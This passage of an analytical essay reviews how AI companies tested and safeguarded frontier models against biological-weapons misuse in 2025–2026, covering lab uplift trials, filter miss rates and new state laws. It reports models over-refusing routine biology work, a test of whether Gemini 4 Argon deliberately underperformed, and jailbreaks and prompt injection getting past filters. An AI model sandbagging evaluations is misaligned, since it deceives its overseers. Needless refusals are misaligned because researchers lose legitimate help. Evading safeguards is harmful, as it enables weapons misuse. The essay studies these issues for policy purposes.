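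Google kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. It now specified that the model should not give concrete help with an attack but may provide abstract or textbook information. It again said red-teamers had tested the safeguards, and it again published no results. Mowshowitz reports that a well-known jailbreaker got past them right away, though he adds that this happens with every new model.

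### The laboratory trial

Google also cited a new kind of evidence, preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, now called Active Site. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. These results did not exist when Google issued its August warning, because the trial ran until 22 August. Google called the results "a useful signal" but did not say what they were.

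Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 of the trial in which novices with AI models finished the core tasks for making a virus no more often than novices with only the internet. A statistical model based on all the tasks estimated a 1.32-fold improvement on the core ones, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35.

The results for individual tasks help explain why the benefit was so small. In growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for this kind of work but did badly at DNA cloning, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI asked for their first supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

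Much of this supports Google's November judgement. It also fits the outside testers' finding in August that Deep Think made errors a novice would not recognise. By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' study of computer-based tasks, novices with models scored 28% on VCT, while those without scored 5%. Google's August assessment relied on answers to questions and on expert opinion, which may make a model look more useful than it would be in a laboratory.

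The trial is a weak test of Deep Think, though. Participants used the ordinary Gemini 2.5 models, and Hong and colleagues do not list Deep Think among the models added during the trial. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer participants succeeded, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask participants to obtain materials. They also warned against using the results to estimate the worst case.

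One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the research group METR (2026), says the result surprised most experts and that several lowered their estimates of the current risk. But the author cautions that the trial covers only one danger, novices doing laboratory work, and may understate what people could do with more practice at using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. The author also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial proves they are needed, since good filters take months to develop. By that standard, Google was right to protect Deep Think in August even if the model never reached the CCL.

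### A lower threshold returns

In April 2026 Google restored something like the earlier warning level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the CCLs and cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A model that reaches the level for CBRN weapons needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not a full safety case. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research institute, welcomed the change but noted that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The researcher also praised a higher security standard that adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, and criticised how little say outsiders have in Google's decisions.

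The new version also allows Google to change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if the alarm was false, because a threshold that every new model crosses is no longer a useful warning. But outsiders can tell whether Google corrected the threshold or relaxed it only if Google publishes the results from before and after the change, which it did not do in November 2025.

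## September 2025 to December 2026: later models, new laws and the state of the norm

By the end of August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, and that safeguards made the models safe to release. Zach Stein-Perlman compared the evidence the four companies had published. Anthropic and OpenAI had outlined how their filters worked and given decent evidence that the filters were hard to defeat, though he thought neither had made a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards and had not said that it used a filter to block dangerous answers. xAI said it had filters, but did not say what they were or how well they worked.

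He was more critical of security against theft. He thought the models of 2025 already needed protection from organised criminals, who might steal the weights and publish them. He believed Google's claim that it met a lower standard, but considered that standard inadequate. Even Anthropic had excluded many insiders from the threats its security standard covered, just before it had to meet that standard.

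Google warned the public about Deep Think on the day of its release, while xAI gave no such warning when it released Grok 4. But Google revealed about as little as xAI about whether its safeguards worked, which makes it difficult to treat Google as the responsible company and xAI as the reckless one.

### xAI's later reports

In November 2025 xAI published some of the missing figures in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). They come from tests of a new filter that checks users' requests before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when xAI added a prompt injection, text meant to manipulate the system into letting the request through. For chemistry, it missed almost none of the direct requests and 12% of those with a prompt injection.

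A request that gets past the filter may still fail, because the model can refuse it. xAI's rule at the time required Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. The filter alone met this limit for direct requests, but for manipulated requests the model would have had to refuse more than three quarters of those the filter missed. xAI did not report how the filter and the model performed together. It also did not report how many harmless questions the filter blocked, so a low miss rate is hard to interpret, since a filter can achieve one by blocking too much.

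In the same report, xAI corrected an error. It had described its refusal test as multilingual, but had run only the English requests for its earlier reports. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it did not. xAI warned that these figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. The near-zero rate in the first Grok 4 report therefore covers only English requests, not those in Chinese or Arabic. xAI deserves credit for announcing this correction, which it had not done when it deleted the UK AI Security Institute's finding from the Grok 4 report.

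xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, was a step back. It again says that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge, but includes no figures for the filter. It also says that the model did worse than people on a test of DNA cloning, although its own table has the model at 67% and people at 60%. xAI probably copied the sentence from the Grok 4.1 report, where it was true. The mistake matters because cloning was one of the tasks on which models gave novices bad advice in the 2025 laboratory trial. Outside evaluators tested an early version of Grok 4.20, but xAI did not name them or publish what they found.

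| Model | Date of report | VCT score | Published results for biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 61% | Filter missed 3% of direct requests and 20% with prompt injection |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 54% | No figures |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 65.5% | Refused 97.9% of dangerous requests |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 67.4% | Refused 100% of dangerous requests |

The VCT scores are only roughly comparable, because xAI used only the text questions for Grok 4.1 and says the later tests included images. All the scores are far above the experts' 22.1%, and nothing suggests that the newer models have less knowledge of virology than Grok 4 did.

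xAI's description of the danger has nevertheless become milder. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) calls the model's knowledge "solid but sub-threshold", and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) likewise places that model below the company's safety thresholds. Neither report says what score would reach the threshold. The Grok 4.6 report refers readers to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), but the framework's sections on CBRN weapons and on accepting risk don't contain a number for biology either. A reader therefore can't tell whether 67.4% is close to the limit or nowhere near it.

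xAI also says that the scores indicate limited uplift "for an already-trained actor". That is an odd choice of person. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have worried mainly about people with little training or few resources, who have more to gain from a model's help. A finding about trained people does not settle how much a beginner would gain.

Without its other safeguards, Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the riskiest questions in a set with no malicious wording, compared with 83.3% for Grok 4.5. On xAI's standard set of jailbreaks, which covers many kinds of harm, the success rate fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but on another public set it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The report says that the additional filters run only "on some deployment surfaces", without specifying which. On the others, a user only has to get past the model's own refusals.

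### Can Grok recognise a disguised hazard?

xAI's early refusal tests used only requests with an obvious criminal purpose. LatchBio, a company in San Francisco that builds biology benchmarks, tests how models handle disguised ones with BioSecBench-Refusal. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Fourteen experts wrote them. A good model refuses the hazardous tasks and completes the routine ones.

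The first results were poor. LatchBio tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. The combinations refused between 1% and 62% of the hazardous tasks and between 7% and 74% of the routine ones, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often. Those that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concluded that the safeguards were reacting to words like "pathogen", which are common in honest papers but had been deliberately left out of the disguised hazardous tasks. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had processed the task.

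On 1 September 2026, xAI announced in *Biosecurity at the frontier* that Grok 4.6 had the best combined score of any model tested. It refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model scored above 50% on both measures.

That is an achievement given how the others did, but 50% is a low bar, because a model that tossed a coin for each task would refuse half of the hazardous tasks and complete half of the routine ones. Grok 4.6 did somewhat better than that, and most of the earlier combinations did worse. It still failed to refuse about two in five disguised hazards. xAI's further claim that Grok refuses dangerous tasks "more reliably than any other frontier system tested" holds only for the combined score, since one combination in the first round refused 62% of the hazards. With only 46 hazardous tasks, a difference of a few points could easily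 be chance.

xAI calls the analysis independent. LatchBio is a separate company and publishes its scores, but its business depends on AI developers. In a job advertisement, LatchBio's *Bioinformatics Engineer* (2026), it says it builds benchmarks that leading AI companies use "to evaluate and train models". LatchBio also reports that the winning version of Grok 4.6 did significantly better than versions it had tested earlier, so xAI changed the model between the tests. xAI may simply have improved its safety training, or it may have trained on similar tasks, which would make the score a poor guide to new disguises. LatchBio's account does not say who paid for the testing. None of this means that the result is wrong, but a test by someone with no AI companies as customers would be more convincing.

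LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model's reasoning rather than from filters. This is probably why Grok did well, since a filter that looks for dangerous topics is likely to miss a hazard buried in a data file. It is also a big change from August 2025, when xAI relied mainly on filters against biological misuse.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages around 1 October 2026. The first users were cyber defenders chosen through Google's Fairwind Program, who received the model without its restrictions on cybersecurity work (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers were to get it later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). The programme is for computer security, not biology, but restricting access to a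 small group of vetted users also means that very few people could try to misuse the model for a weapon.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far broader than the report for Deep Think. Its section on CBRN weapons assesses the model against both the CCL and the lower Tracked Capability Level that Google had introduced in April. It also covers testing by independent outsiders and examines whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly. This question now matters to every developer, because a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to do well.

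Google's report now also covers safeguards, which it had left out in 2025. It has sections on how well the safeguards cover CBRN requests, how Google judges the severity of a jailbreak, and how well the chemical and biological safeguards withstand attacks. At least in scope, the report is much closer to OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent than to Google's report on Deep Think.

### What the laws require

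The argument over Grok 4 and Deep Think involved three possible norms, which companies have not followed equally: publishing their tests when they release a model, adding safeguards when they cannot rule out danger, and proving that the safeguards work.

Publishing tests is now normal among the four companies, including xAI. OpenAI's November 2026 report on GPT-6.2 has about 16 pages on biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights several tests that go well beyond question sets. One measures whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. Much of xAI's evidence still comes from question sets.

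The habit is weaker outside this group. By December 2025, 20 companies had made the Seoul summit commitment to publish a safety framework, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 that had published one.

California has turned part of this norm into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to publish, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks to include expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If xAI released a model like Grok 4 today without a report, it would probably be breaking the law.

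Laws in two more states, New York and Illinois, take effect on 1 January 2027. New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California allows 15 days for incident reports. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

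Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it. At the end of July 2025, three weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI announced that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to other parts, especially the rules on copyright.

The laws do much less to make companies add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model is dangerous. All four companies did so in 2025, and xAI has kept its safeguards while describing its newer models as below the threshold. But each company still decides what its threshold is and whether a model has reached it. California can hold a company to its own framework, and how strict that obligation is depends on what the company put in the framework.

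xAI's framework illustrates the problem. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with SB 53, still contained the rule that Grok must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. It was a flawed rule, but an outsider with the test results could have checked it. The sections of the June 2026 version that deal with CBRN risks and with approving a release do not include it. They follow the EU code instead. xAI now says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety, whereas its August 2025 framework had allowed expected benefits to outweigh them. It also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and its security goals now cover insiders and state-sponsored attackers as well as thieves without government backing.

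Most of these changes are improvements on paper, but "acceptable" is much harder for a regulator to test than "fewer than one in 20". A law that enforces companies' own promises also gives them a reason to make vaguer ones, whether or not that was xAI's motive.

The norm that companies should publish evidence that their safeguards work remains the weakest. Anthropic and OpenAI published substantial evidence in 2025, Google has begun to report such evidence, and xAI published its filter's miss rates for Grok 4.1 but not for the three later models. None of the American laws sets a minimum standard for a filter. The Illinois audits could eventually help, but only if auditors test the safeguards. An auditor who only checks that a company followed its own procedures would learn little about whether a determined person can get past the safeguards.

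### Do one company's filters matter?

Even the best-protected models sometimes fail, so xAI should not be held to a standard that nobody meets. No combination in LatchBio's first round caught as many as two thirds of the disguised hazards. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked these users voluntarily and that no law would have required it to.

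Safeguards also fail by blocking harmless research. Marshall and eight co-authors (2026) introduce a benchmark called BioTIER and find that some models freely give out high-risk information while others refuse harmless science. The benchmark sorts biological content by risk so that developers can block the most dangerous material and leave ordinary research alone. Excessive blocking also affects safety, because a company whose filter frustrates biologists will be tempted to loosen it.

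But an imperfect filter can still protect people. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's research suggests that a weapons project would last weeks or months, and even a filter that misses one request in five would stop many of the questions asked in that time. Anthropic's five cases are evidence that people use its model for worrying work, but also that the company was checking for it. The failures are therefore a reason to ask every company to publish its figures.

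The availability of open-weight models is a more serious objection because, as Stein-Perlman had pointed out about Grok 4, attackers can use them instead. Suppose someone would have a 2% chance of success with the best unprotected model and a 3% chance with Gemini. A perfect filter on Gemini would then reduce the risk from 3% to 2%. As open-weight models catch up, the filter's benefit shrinks, and the company has to protect its next model to get the same benefit again.

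The filters' effect today therefore depends on what the best open-weight models can do in biology, and developers of those models have not always published tests of this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists no such tests for DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Filters at the leading companies still delay attackers' access to the strongest capabilities, because these companies' newest models are usually the most capable. Governments could use the delay to strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, where Gounder also sees gaps.
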